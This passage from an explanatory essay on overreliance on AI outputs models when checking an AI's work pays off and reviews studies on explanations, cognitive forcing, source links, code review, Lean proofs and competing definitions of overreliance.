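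An earlier study by Wang and Yin supports the same conclusion. According to Zhang and colleagues, explanations of this kind led to more appropriate reliance on a task that participants knew more about, but not on one they knew less about. The tasks differed in other ways too, as did the mazes and biographies. A stronger test would vary search effort and the reader's knowledge separately within one task.

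The second experiment in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) comes close to isolating search. Thirty people looked for a small fracture in pictures of 81 chocolate bars, with five seconds per picture. A simulated AI classified each bar as faulty or not, and in half of the trials it also drew a red box around the supposed fault. Participants knew what a fracture looked like, so their main difficulty was finding it.

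A correctly placed box cut people's error rate from 32.7% to 1.9% and their average time from 3.2 seconds to 1.2. The thesis predicts this improvement when an explanation removes the need to search and the person can recognise the answer.

In other trials, the AI was right that the chocolate was faulty but drew the box around an intact bar. Errors rose from 29.3% without a box to 54.1% with one. Eye tracking showed that the time people spent looking at the rest of the picture fell from 2.6 seconds to 1.6. They checked the box, saw nothing wrong, and often declared the chocolate sound. The box made one bar quick to check, but ruling out a fault still required checking the other 80.

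By the usual definition, those errors are underreliance, because people rejected a correct answer after seeing a bad reason for it. Boxes still reduced errors across all trials from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most boxes were correct. Whether they help overall depends on how often they are misplaced.

Explanations can sometimes supply knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving people information about the subject rather than about how the AI works. They mention a system that supports its medical recommendations with references to published research, and another that explains a heart diagnosis with diagrams of the murmur. A doctor could learn something from either that helps her judge the answer. But if the AI also wrote or selected the information, she may have to check that as well.

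### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is another way to try to reduce overreliance, by making people think before they see or accept the AI's advice. The designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, such as a delay before the suggestion, add time or effort to accepting the advice, but they don't make the advice easier to check.

With V at 50 and L at 400, the bookkeeper's average totals are 40 minutes for accepting a script, 56 for checking it and 60 for writing her own. If the software delays the script by 20 minutes, the first two totals rise to 60 and 76. Accepting is then no better than working alone, but it is still 16 minutes better than checking, because the delay adds the same amount to both. Waiting makes checking more attractive only if she uses the time to do some of the checking work.

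If the software makes her write her own script first, she spends 60 minutes whatever she does next, so accepting the AI's script no longer saves her any effort. She avoids the AI's errors but spends 20 minutes more per script than she would have lost on average by accepting. The requirement could still be worthwhile if errors also waste other people's time. If each error wastes 1,000 minutes across everyone affected, accepting wastes an average of 100 minutes per script, 40 more than she spends writing her own.

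In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) points out that forcing designs still explain only the AI's own decision. Miller would drop the recommendation and have the AI help people weigh the evidence for and against several options, so there would be no answer to accept unchecked. In the cost model, such a tool lowers D instead of V, although people would still need to know whether the evidence was accurate.

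A partial explanation combines the two approaches by giving people some help with checking and leaving them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Each participant saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

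In both experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full explanations. If people overrelied mainly because they didn't think enough, leaving gaps for them to fill should have helped more than showing everything. The results fit the verification account better, since a full explanation leaves less to work out. They don't rule out that forcing people to think also helps, because the gaps may have made people think harder while also making the answer harder to check.

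*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that participants in these experiments engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing may therefore have the least effect where people lack the knowledge to check an answer, which is also where highlights failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

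It may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found that it mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition, and such people also gained more from explanations in the partial-explanation experiments. But in a study of loan approvals, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people with high and low need for cognition.

Most of this research covers single sessions. De Jong warns that in ordinary work, people may learn to answer repeated prompts without thinking, as they do with computer warnings. Employers who measure speed may also prefer a tool that doesn't slow their staff down.

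## What it costs to check language-model output

Looking up a date takes seconds, but checking a long summary can mean reading the whole source document. V and d therefore differ by kind of output, and a figure for one kind is little help in estimating another. Researchers have measured them best for short factual answers, while most of the evidence for summaries and code is indirect.

### Factual answers

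Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers and often link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how each addition affects what people accept. They asked 308 US adults eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional chatbot whose responses the researchers had prepared in advance.

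Theta was right on four of the eight questions, but participants didn't know this and got no feedback. Some responses contained only the answer. Others added a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. Each participant saw all four formats, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
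|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

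Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. For right answers without sources, an explanation multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.60, standard error 0.19).

Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When a response had no explanation, adding sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant (coefficient −0.83, standard error 0.27), although the rise for right answers alone was not. When a response had both an explanation and sources, people accepted wrong answers about as often as when it had neither.

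Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, 45 opened at least one on all four questions that had sources, and 74 did so on one to three of those questions. People who opened a source spent an average of 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. If the two groups would otherwise have done equally well, opening a source corrected about 17% of the errors that people would have accepted. This puts V at about one minute and d at about 0.17. Both are rough estimates because people chose whether to open the links. The sources were mostly accurate, but each link led to a whole page, and readers still had to find the relevant fact and apply it to the question.

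Theta was wrong half the time, so a one-minute check that finds 17% of errors is worthwhile only if an error wastes at least 12 minutes more than finding the answer alone would take. Participants received $3.75 whether they were right or wrong, so they had no financial incentive to check the answers.

People may take a source as proof even if they don't open it. Participants wrote that links made Theta's answers more credible, and 29 of them said they had rejected an answer because it had none. For right answers without an explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 on a seven-point scale, though people opened a source only 28% of the time. An increase that large probably didn't come only from the people who opened one.

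Unopened links did not lead people to accept more wrong answers in this experiment. People who left the links closed were right on 24.2% of the questions Theta got wrong, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. But every link was real and relevant. A chatbot that attached irrelevant links might seem just as credible, even though the links didn't support its answers.

Some errors were visible in the response itself. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil put more than two thirds of South Americans there, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Dividing one number by the other gives about half, which exposes the error. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, so part of the difference may be due to the questions.

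### Who looks at the evidence

Unlike people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who could open only the links they were given, the 199 people in *The Decision to Verify* could look anywhere. They answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer in view and a button that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot was right on three of the six questions.

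*The Decision to Verify* reports that 82 people visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 on none, which leaves 54 who did so on only some. But the researchers classed 115 people's descriptions of themselves as conditional checking, where the decision to check depends on the answer or the question. People's accounts of when they check may therefore not accurately describe what they do.

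People were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to visit one if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less likely if they trusted chatbots in general.

The cost model predicts much the same all-or-nothing pattern, although the pattern looks like habit and the researchers conclude that the decision depends mainly on the user. The six questions carried the same small payment and took similar effort to look up, so someone who weighed the costs and expected the same error rate on each would check all six or none.

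Visiting more websites did not make people more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which web pages disagree, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito, and the right one was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India. Someone who searched for a second opinion could easily find the same mistake, and a check has a low d when its source contains the error.

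People look at evidence much more often when it is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the system got wrong. Beside each verdict were two evidence documents that participants could open with a click. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

The difference from Kim and colleagues' result reflects the task as well as convenience. Participants in this study were asked to imagine deciding whether to release a fact-check, which gave them a reason to read the evidence. In early tests, the researchers had asked people whether each claim was true, and several ignored the AI and read the documents, which is also how they would have checked its verdict. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and added a five-minute limit.

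The experiment compared two kinds of explanation. One group saw verdict explanations, which gave reasons for the AI's conclusion. Another saw uncertainty explanations, which described the agreements and conflicts in the evidence that made the AI more or less certain. A third group saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage.

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
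|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People who were given explanations read less of the evidence, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. The explanations may have saved them some reading without making them miss more errors. With about 70 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only medium or larger effects, so it could have missed a modest increase in errors. Choosing "more research" also took no work, whereas in an ordinary job the person who chose it would have to do the research.

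### Research and summaries

Researchers who use language models in their own work have more at stake and more practice in checking sources. For *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics each spend half an hour on tasks they had already planned to do with a language model, such as finding papers, summarising them and learning about a topic. The academics thought aloud as they worked.

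Academics checked summaries of papers they knew, at least selectively, but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers unchecked. This makes sense in terms of effort, because someone who has read a paper can notice a mistake from memory, so V is low and d is high, while someone who hasn't must read it first. But readers are also least likely to notice an error by chance when they don't know the paper.

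Six participants noticed inaccuracies but accepted them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model and accepted it because the difference didn't matter for her purpose. The usual definition counts this as overreliance, even though she had found the error and judged that L was close to zero.

Another common choice, made by six participants, was to put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a protocol or a dataset. A person who uses only five of 50 suggested facts avoids 45 checks by waiting. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the postponed check may never happen, especially with new researchers. An unchecked claim can also influence which papers a person reads next, long before she cites it.

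The checks often failed. Links led to outdated or unrelated pages. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Others copied a phrase from the response and searched for it in the original paper, which doesn't work when the model has reworded the passage. One person searched for "mind perception theory", found nothing, and had to shorten the search to "mind perception".

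The same person checked one quotation, found it accurate, and did not check the next two. At 95% confidence, one successful check rules out only error rates above 95%.

Omissions are harder to check than false statements because there is no sentence to look up. *Writing literature reviews with AI*, a 2026 comparison of ways to produce such reviews, reports that one AI-written review left out eleven of the papers the researchers had assigned to it. Finding the gap took little work because there was a list of papers to compare with the review. Someone who had asked for "the most relevant papers" would have had no list and would have had to search for the papers herself.

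The analyst with the flood report faces both problems. Suppose the summary gives a page number for each of its 100 claims, and she needs two minutes to check each claim. She can check them all in 3 hours 20 minutes instead of seven hours. But she will have read only the pages the model cited, so she could miss a recommendation that the summary leaves out.

She could instead pick pages at random from the report and check whether the summary covers their main points. Checking ten pages would take her about 20 minutes and could show that the summary leaves out a great deal. But if the summary omits a recommendation that is on just one of the 200 pages, she has a 5% chance of picking that page. To be sure that nothing important is missing, she has to read the whole report.

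### Code

For code, researchers have mostly measured the time for the whole task, which sets an upper limit on the time spent checking. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, has timed experienced open-source developers in two studies. In the 2025 trial, the developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. At that rate, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, including prompting, waiting, checking and rewriting.

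The follow-up used AI tools from late 2025. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are uncertain. METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up, and that the gain could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

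If the 18% estimate is right, the same one-hour task now takes 49 minutes with AI, so checking takes at most that long and probably much less. But time per task is becoming a worse measure of effort. Many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

These figures cover the developer who uses the AI. In most companies, a colleague also reviews the code, and the extra checking can fall on that person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the shared code.

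The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of developers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The company approached its target after ten months, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

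Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the added ones were larger. A reviewer working the same hours would have half as long for each. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting.

Shorter reviews do not necessarily let more errors through. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and the rate of fixes after merging stayed flat. Perhaps automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or many of the earlier comments had never caught serious errors. But both figures include only errors that somebody noticed, so they would miss a security flaw that nobody has found.

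He and colleagues describe the company as an unusually favourable case because it placed no limits on AI use and encouraged experiments. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study counts pull requests, not minutes, so it shows that the burden of checking grew but doesn't give a value for V.

### What a test can verify

Programmers can also check code by running it. In a test, they run the program on an input whose correct output is known and compare the program's output with the correct one. The bookkeeper did this when she ran the script on one month of records that she had merged by hand.

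A passed test shows that the script works on that input, but other inputs may expose an error. If the test month contained no refunds, a script that counts refunds as donations would pass. A script that combines two donors with the same name would also pass if no two donors that month shared a name. The earlier calculation assumed that her six-minute comparison would expose every error. If it finds 60% of them, her expected total with L at 400 rises from 12 to about 26 minutes, which is still less than the 40 minutes she would expect to lose by accepting the script unchecked.

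When L is 2,000, as with wrong tax receipts, her expected total with the same test is about 90 minutes, so she would do better to write the script herself in 60. The test takes no longer, but the errors it misses now do too much harm.

She can improve d by choosing inputs likely to cause trouble, such as a refund, a missing date and two donors called Maria Silva. She can also check that the total in the merged file equals the sum of the totals in the two original files. This takes a minute and catches most lost or duplicated records, but not a donation credited to the wrong person.

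A language model can write the tests too, which saves time, but if it misunderstood the instructions, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose the bookkeeper asked for "total donations per person" and meant the amount left after refunds. The model might write a script that ignores refunds and a test that does the same. The test would pass, and she would find the error only by reading the test and noticing that it ignores refunds.

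### Mathematical proofs

Machines can check work most completely in mathematics. Lean, a proof-checking program, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. A mathematician or an AI first has to formalise the theorem and its proof, which means writing them in Lean's formal language. Lean can then check a proof of thousands of lines without anyone reading it.

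In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

To check an unformalised proof, a specialist has to follow the argument and decide whether each step is valid. A single gap can invalidate the result, and it may be in a step that looks easy. If each manuscript took a week, one specialist would need about 14 years to check 722. Proving the theorem without the model is rarely an alternative, because a new theorem is one that nobody has proved before. In practice, the choice is to accept the result, check it or leave it unused.

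A specialist reviewing a Lean proof doesn't need to read the argument, because Lean checks that it establishes the theorem's formal statement. The specialist still has to read that statement, because Lean can't check that it means what the manuscript claims.

A mismatch can be easy to overlook. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula with subtraction can mean something different in Lean than in a textbook. A theorem may also have a valid proof but be useless because it assumes something that is never true. For example, anyone can prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

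The reader therefore has to examine the statement, the definitions it depends on, and any extra axioms the proof assumes. These may fill a page when the proof fills hundreds, so V is much lower. An expert can still need a long time to read them if the theorem relies on many new definitions.

### Tools for checking text

No program can check most text the way Lean checks proofs, so developers try to help people check it themselves. One approach is to cite the exact passage that supports a claim, so that readers don't have to search a whole linked page for it. This should help if Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability is right.

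But an accurate quotation can still mislead. One claim in the fact-checking experiment was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without ever generating the energy needed to build it. The claim came from a real text, but the text was describing badly placed windmills, and it added that a well-placed one could generate that much energy in three years or less. A reader who saw only the first half of the passage would have confirmed a false claim. Readers therefore need to check the surrounding text too, which raises V again.

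Another approach is to highlight the parts of a response that the model is least certain about. According to Kim and colleagues, some ways of showing uncertainty improved reliance in earlier studies and others did not. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. The researchers had arranged the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness, so it could not help people tell which verdicts were correct.

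Whether highlights help depends on what share of the errors they contain. Suppose the bookkeeper's full 50-minute reading would find 80% of errors, and a tool highlights a tenth of the script, which she can read in five minutes. With L at 400, if the highlighted lines contain 60% of the errors, reading only those lines lowers her expected total from 40 minutes to about 29. If they contain just 10% of the errors, as a random tenth of the script would on average, the total is about 42, and she would do better to skip the check.

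A third tool is another AI. *The Decision to Verify* found that people who consulted other chatbots or AI search summaries were more accurate overall. But people were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did, so those who look for a second AI opinion may just be better at such questions.

Two models can also make the same mistakes. The best evidence comes from a different task, reviewing scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together covered 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel commented on, but only 46.3% of the specific criticisms. So a second or third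 AI opinion adds less than another person's would.

AI reviewers found real problems that people had missed. Of the points that only the AI raised, 81.8% were correct. The rest were false alarms that an author would have to spend time dismissing.

The overlap matters when someone uses a second model to decide whether to check further. Suppose one script in ten is faulty and a second model catches 70% of the faults without raising false alarms. About 3.2% of the scripts it passes are faulty. But if it shares half of the first model's mistakes and catches 70% of the others, 6.7% of the scripts it passes are faulty. If L is 1,000 and a perfect reading takes 50 minutes, the bookkeeper should accept a passed script in the first case and read it in the second. If she wrongly assumes that the two models make separate mistakes, she will skip a check that is worth doing.

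Asking the same model again may be even less useful. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. Participants changed their answer in three of the 47 repeated tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight.

The main danger with tools of this kind is that they can make people feel they have checked an answer without making them more likely to find an error. In the main experiment, people who saw a wrong answer on its own wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time. When the answer came with an explanation and sources, they wanted to ask one only 25.6% of the time, and their average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.61. Yet they accepted 76.9% of these wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw the answer alone.

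This would look like a success in a user survey, because people were more satisfied and saw less need to ask anything else. To find out whether a tool makes checking easier, its developers have to give people outputs with known errors and record how long they take and how many errors they find.

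## Defining overreliance relative to the effort of checking

A person who knows how long a check takes and how many errors it finds can work out whether it is worth making. The usual definition of overreliance depends only on whether the accepted output was wrong, and leaves out both figures. Three other definitions compare a person's choice with the best one she could have made, but only one of them includes the effort of checking.

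### Four definitions

The usual definition is outcome-graded, meaning that it judges reliance by whether the output turned out to be right. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. The definition also implies that a patient who saw the best doctor in the world and had bad luck relied on the doctor inappropriately. It can even give identical cases opposite verdicts. Suppose an AI predicts that two loan applicants with identical details will repay, and one defaults. Under this definition, a lender who accepted both predictions relied appropriately in one case and overrelied in the other, though she had no way to tell the applicants apart.

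A perfect score on this definition is also a poor measure of how well people do the work. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery classifies 80% of images correctly alone, Blake 50% and the AI 10%. The AI's explanations let both people recognise when it is right, so they accept only its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves. Both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, but Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake 55%.

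Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, in which a person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's answer when she should expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. What she should expect depends on the information she uses. For example, a photographer who goes only by past results will leave her camera on automatic exposure, while one who also looks at the scene will override it in a snowy landscape, where it can fail.

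This definition compares accuracy and ignores effort. Suppose the bookkeeper gets 5% of her own scripts wrong and the AI gets 10% wrong. She then counts as overrelying whenever she uses one of the AI's scripts, even if writing her own would take an hour and she only needs the script for a rough chart.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the strategy-graded idea into a measurement. They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define her reliance level γ as the share of those cases in which she goes with the AI:

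γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer).

They compare γ with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one with the higher expected score. A person overrelies if she sides with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, and underrelies if she does so less often.

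The effort-relative definition comes from the cost model. A person overrelies if she uses an output unchecked when

pd(L − D) > V,

which means that the check would have saved more on average than it took. A seven-hour check of the flood report summary would have saved the analyst 0.1 × 0.8 × (20 − 10) = 0.8 hours on average, so she did not overrely, whether or not the summary contains an error.

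### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

Guo and colleagues' method also separates two ways of losing points. Suppose a reader and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 short reviews but only 25% of the 40 long ones.

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the short reviews and the reader on the long ones, which gives 54 + 30 = 84 correct answers and an appropriate reliance level of 60%. Always following the AI would give 64 correct answers and always following the reader 36. The baseline is the better of these, 64, so knowing when to follow each one adds at most 20 correct answers.

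One reader follows the AI on all 60 short reviews and 20 of the long ones, and gets 74 right. Her reliance level is 80%, so she overrelies, and this loses her half of the possible gain, (84 − 74)/20. Guo and colleagues call this fraction the reliance loss.

Another reader follows the AI on 50 short reviews and 10 long ones. Her reliance level is exactly 60%, so by this definition she neither overrelies nor underrelies. But she gets only 71 right, because she followed the AI on some of the wrong reviews. Her discrimination loss is (84 − 71)/20, or 65%. In general, this loss is the gap between a person's score and the best possible score at the same reliance level.

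Counts graded by outcome can hide this difference. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 reviews, and a reader accepts all ten of its errors and rejects eight of its correct answers. She gets 82 right. Her overreliance in the usual sense is 100%, and most of her mistakes are errors she accepted. Yet if she can't tell which answers are wrong, she would do better by accepting all 100, which would get her 90 right. Guo and colleagues point to this contradiction in published studies where people did worse than the AI alone, but the researchers attributed the loss mainly to people accepting its errors.

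Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from adding their answers to the AI's. They conclude that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone. Showing people the AI's overall accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting words in the review, with a similar reliance loss. This is surprising because the accuracy figure is the same for every review, so it can't help people tell which answers to doubt.

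The second reanalysis concerns the logic questions that Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people with and without explanations. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed because people overrelied. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but find that this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. Helping them spot its wrong answers could therefore have done much more good than warning them to trust it less.

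In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's prediction from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

The size of the discrimination losses depends on the strong assumption that the outcomes in the data are certain. Guo and colleagues used this assumption to estimate the ideal score, so their ideal decision-maker in effect knows the right answer in each case. No person could reach that upper limit when predicting re-arrest, because a defendant's profile doesn't determine what the defendant will do. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held with a more cautious estimate that groups similar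 cases.

### An ideal reasoner has no use for explanations

Guo and colleagues mention in a footnote that explanations would not change what their ideal decision-maker does. An explanation adds no information to the case and the AI's answer, which the ideal decision-maker already takes in perfectly and without effort. For example, a 50×50 maze already determines which exit is real, so a highlighted route gives the ideal decision-maker no new information. The route made a large difference to people in the maze studies because it saved them the search.

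In the cost model, the ideal decision-maker has V = 0 and d = 1. When the input determines the correct answer, as a source document determines whether a summary is accurate, this decision-maker never prefers a wrong answer to a right one. For these tasks, the decision-theoretic and outcome-graded definitions give almost the same results. They differ mainly for predictions, such as re-arrest or loan default, where even the ideal decision-maker will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

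The definition also needs the person's own answer. Guo and colleagues recommend collecting it before the person sees the AI's answer, which works well for a hotel review. For a script, the bookkeeper would first have to spend an hour writing her own. By then the AI's script could no longer save her any effort, so the measure can't show whether she was right to avoid writing one herself.

### The same cases under each definition

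The table applies all four definitions to the same cases. In the three script cases, the AI gets 10% of scripts wrong and the bookkeeper gets 5% wrong. She takes 60 minutes to write a script, and a check finds every error. Fok and Weld invented the remaining case, in which a person who is right 60% of the time accepts a wrong answer from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time.

The decision-theoretic definition describes a rate over many cases, so its column shows whether the ideal decision-maker would have accepted the output in the case described. For the scripts, this assumes that the bookkeeper had written her own script and that it gave a different result.

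| Case | Outcome-graded | Strategy-graded | Decision-theoretic | Effort-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty script for a rough chart (V = 50, L = 100) | overreliance | overreliance | overreliance | appropriate |
| Correct script for tax receipts (V = 6, L = 2,000) | appropriate | overreliance | appropriate | overreliance |
| AI that is right 99.999% of the time makes an error | overreliance | appropriate | appropriate, unless the input reveals the error | appropriate |
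| Faulty script (V = 6, L = 500); she thinks 1% are faulty | overreliance | overreliance on the true rate, appropriate on hers | overreliance | overreliance on the true rate, appropriate on hers |

The outcome-graded and effort-relative definitions lead to opposite judgments in each of the first three cases. Checking the chart script would have taken 50 minutes and saved 3.5 minutes on average. Checking the tax script would have taken 6 minutes and saved 184, so the bookkeeper overrelied by the effort-relative definition even though nothing went wrong. A check saves slightly less than it otherwise would because she may replace a faulty script with another faulty one.

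The strategy-graded verdict is the same for both scripts because the AI is less accurate than she is on both. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is far more accurate than the person, so the verdict is reversed and accepting its answer is appropriate. Accepting it is also appropriate under the effort-relative definition, unless an error would be serious enough to justify checking. If a check took 6 minutes and redoing the task took an hour, checking would be worthwhile only if an error lost about a million minutes, or eight years of full-time work. Some errors are that serious, and an AI that gives answers to a great many people will eventually make one.

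### Two gaps in the effort-relative definition

The condition pd(L − D) > V compares checking an output with accepting it unchecked, but leaves out the option of not using it. If a script for tax receipts took 200 minutes to check, the bookkeeper could accept it unchecked under this definition, even though writing her own would be far better. Any use of an output that nobody could check would also be acceptable.

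A second condition closes this gap. A person also overrelies if she accepts an output unchecked when the expected loss from doing so is greater than the cost of the best alternative. For someone who makes no mistakes, this means pL > D. If she can't write scripts, D could be the cost of hiring a programmer, or the value she would lose by going without a script.

The definition also applies to only one output at a time. When the bookkeeper needed 300 scripts, no single check was worth 50 minutes, but checking 30 of them first saved her about 26 hours because it showed how reliable the rest were. Skipping every check was a mistake, even though each skip was reasonable on its own. For repeated work, the definition should apply to her plan for the whole batch and count what she learns from each check as part of what it saves.

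### Complacency and optimal checking

Researchers who study how people monitor machines met the same problem decades ago in defining "complacency", their term for monitoring an automated system too little. An operator who watches several instruments can miss a fault because she is looking at the wrong one, even if she divides her attention as well as anyone could, so a missed fault doesn't prove she was complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should compare how often an operator checks with how often she would check under an optimal schedule, instead of counting the faults she misses.

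Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, built on this proposal. They asked 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and suggested repairs. For each fault, the researchers listed the readings a person would need to verify the diagnosis, and recorded the share each participant looked at before ordering the repair. On average, participants looked at 60% of the necessary readings.

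The last diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of participants ordered the wrong repair. Those who caught the error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on nine earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who didn't. But about a fifth of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had looked at every reading they needed.

The researchers counted anything below 100% as some degree of complacency, but complete checking isn't necessarily optimal. Participants had two other tasks to do, and each reading disappeared ten seconds after they clicked on it, so checking took time away from those tasks. The 60% average comes from the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. Looking at 60% of the readings may have been too little, but judging that requires V, p and L as well as the score.

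*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* comes closer to the effort-relative definition. It assigns a penalty to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, and calculates the best way to divide it. In data from an earlier experiment, people with very reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than this optimum, but they became more efficient over time. That improvement is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that complacency had caused their poor monitoring.

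In this model, the optimal schedule did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but in the bookkeeper's cost model, a check is worth more when errors are more common. So two researchers who both define overreliance by optimal checking can disagree about whether a particular user is overreliant, because they calculate the optimum from different assumptions.

Philosophers have allowed for effort more informally. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, use "weak automation bias" for following a system's advice without consulting "readily accessible" evidence against it. They add that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. Both qualifications in effect limit the concept to cases where V is low enough, though the paper gives no figure.

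They distinguish this from strong automation bias, in which a person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The effort-relative definition doesn't cover that behaviour, because the person checked and then ignored the result. Some participants who looked at every reading and still ordered the wrong repair may have done this, while others may have misread what they saw.

### A benchmark that calculates when checking pays

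Researchers studying people usually have to estimate V, p and L. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) avoid this by specifying every probability and cost in advance. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a decision-maker works with partners who sometimes fail and makes three decisions in a row about whether to rely on them, test them, help them or take over. For each decision, they calculated which choice has the lowest expected total cost, including its effect on later decisions.

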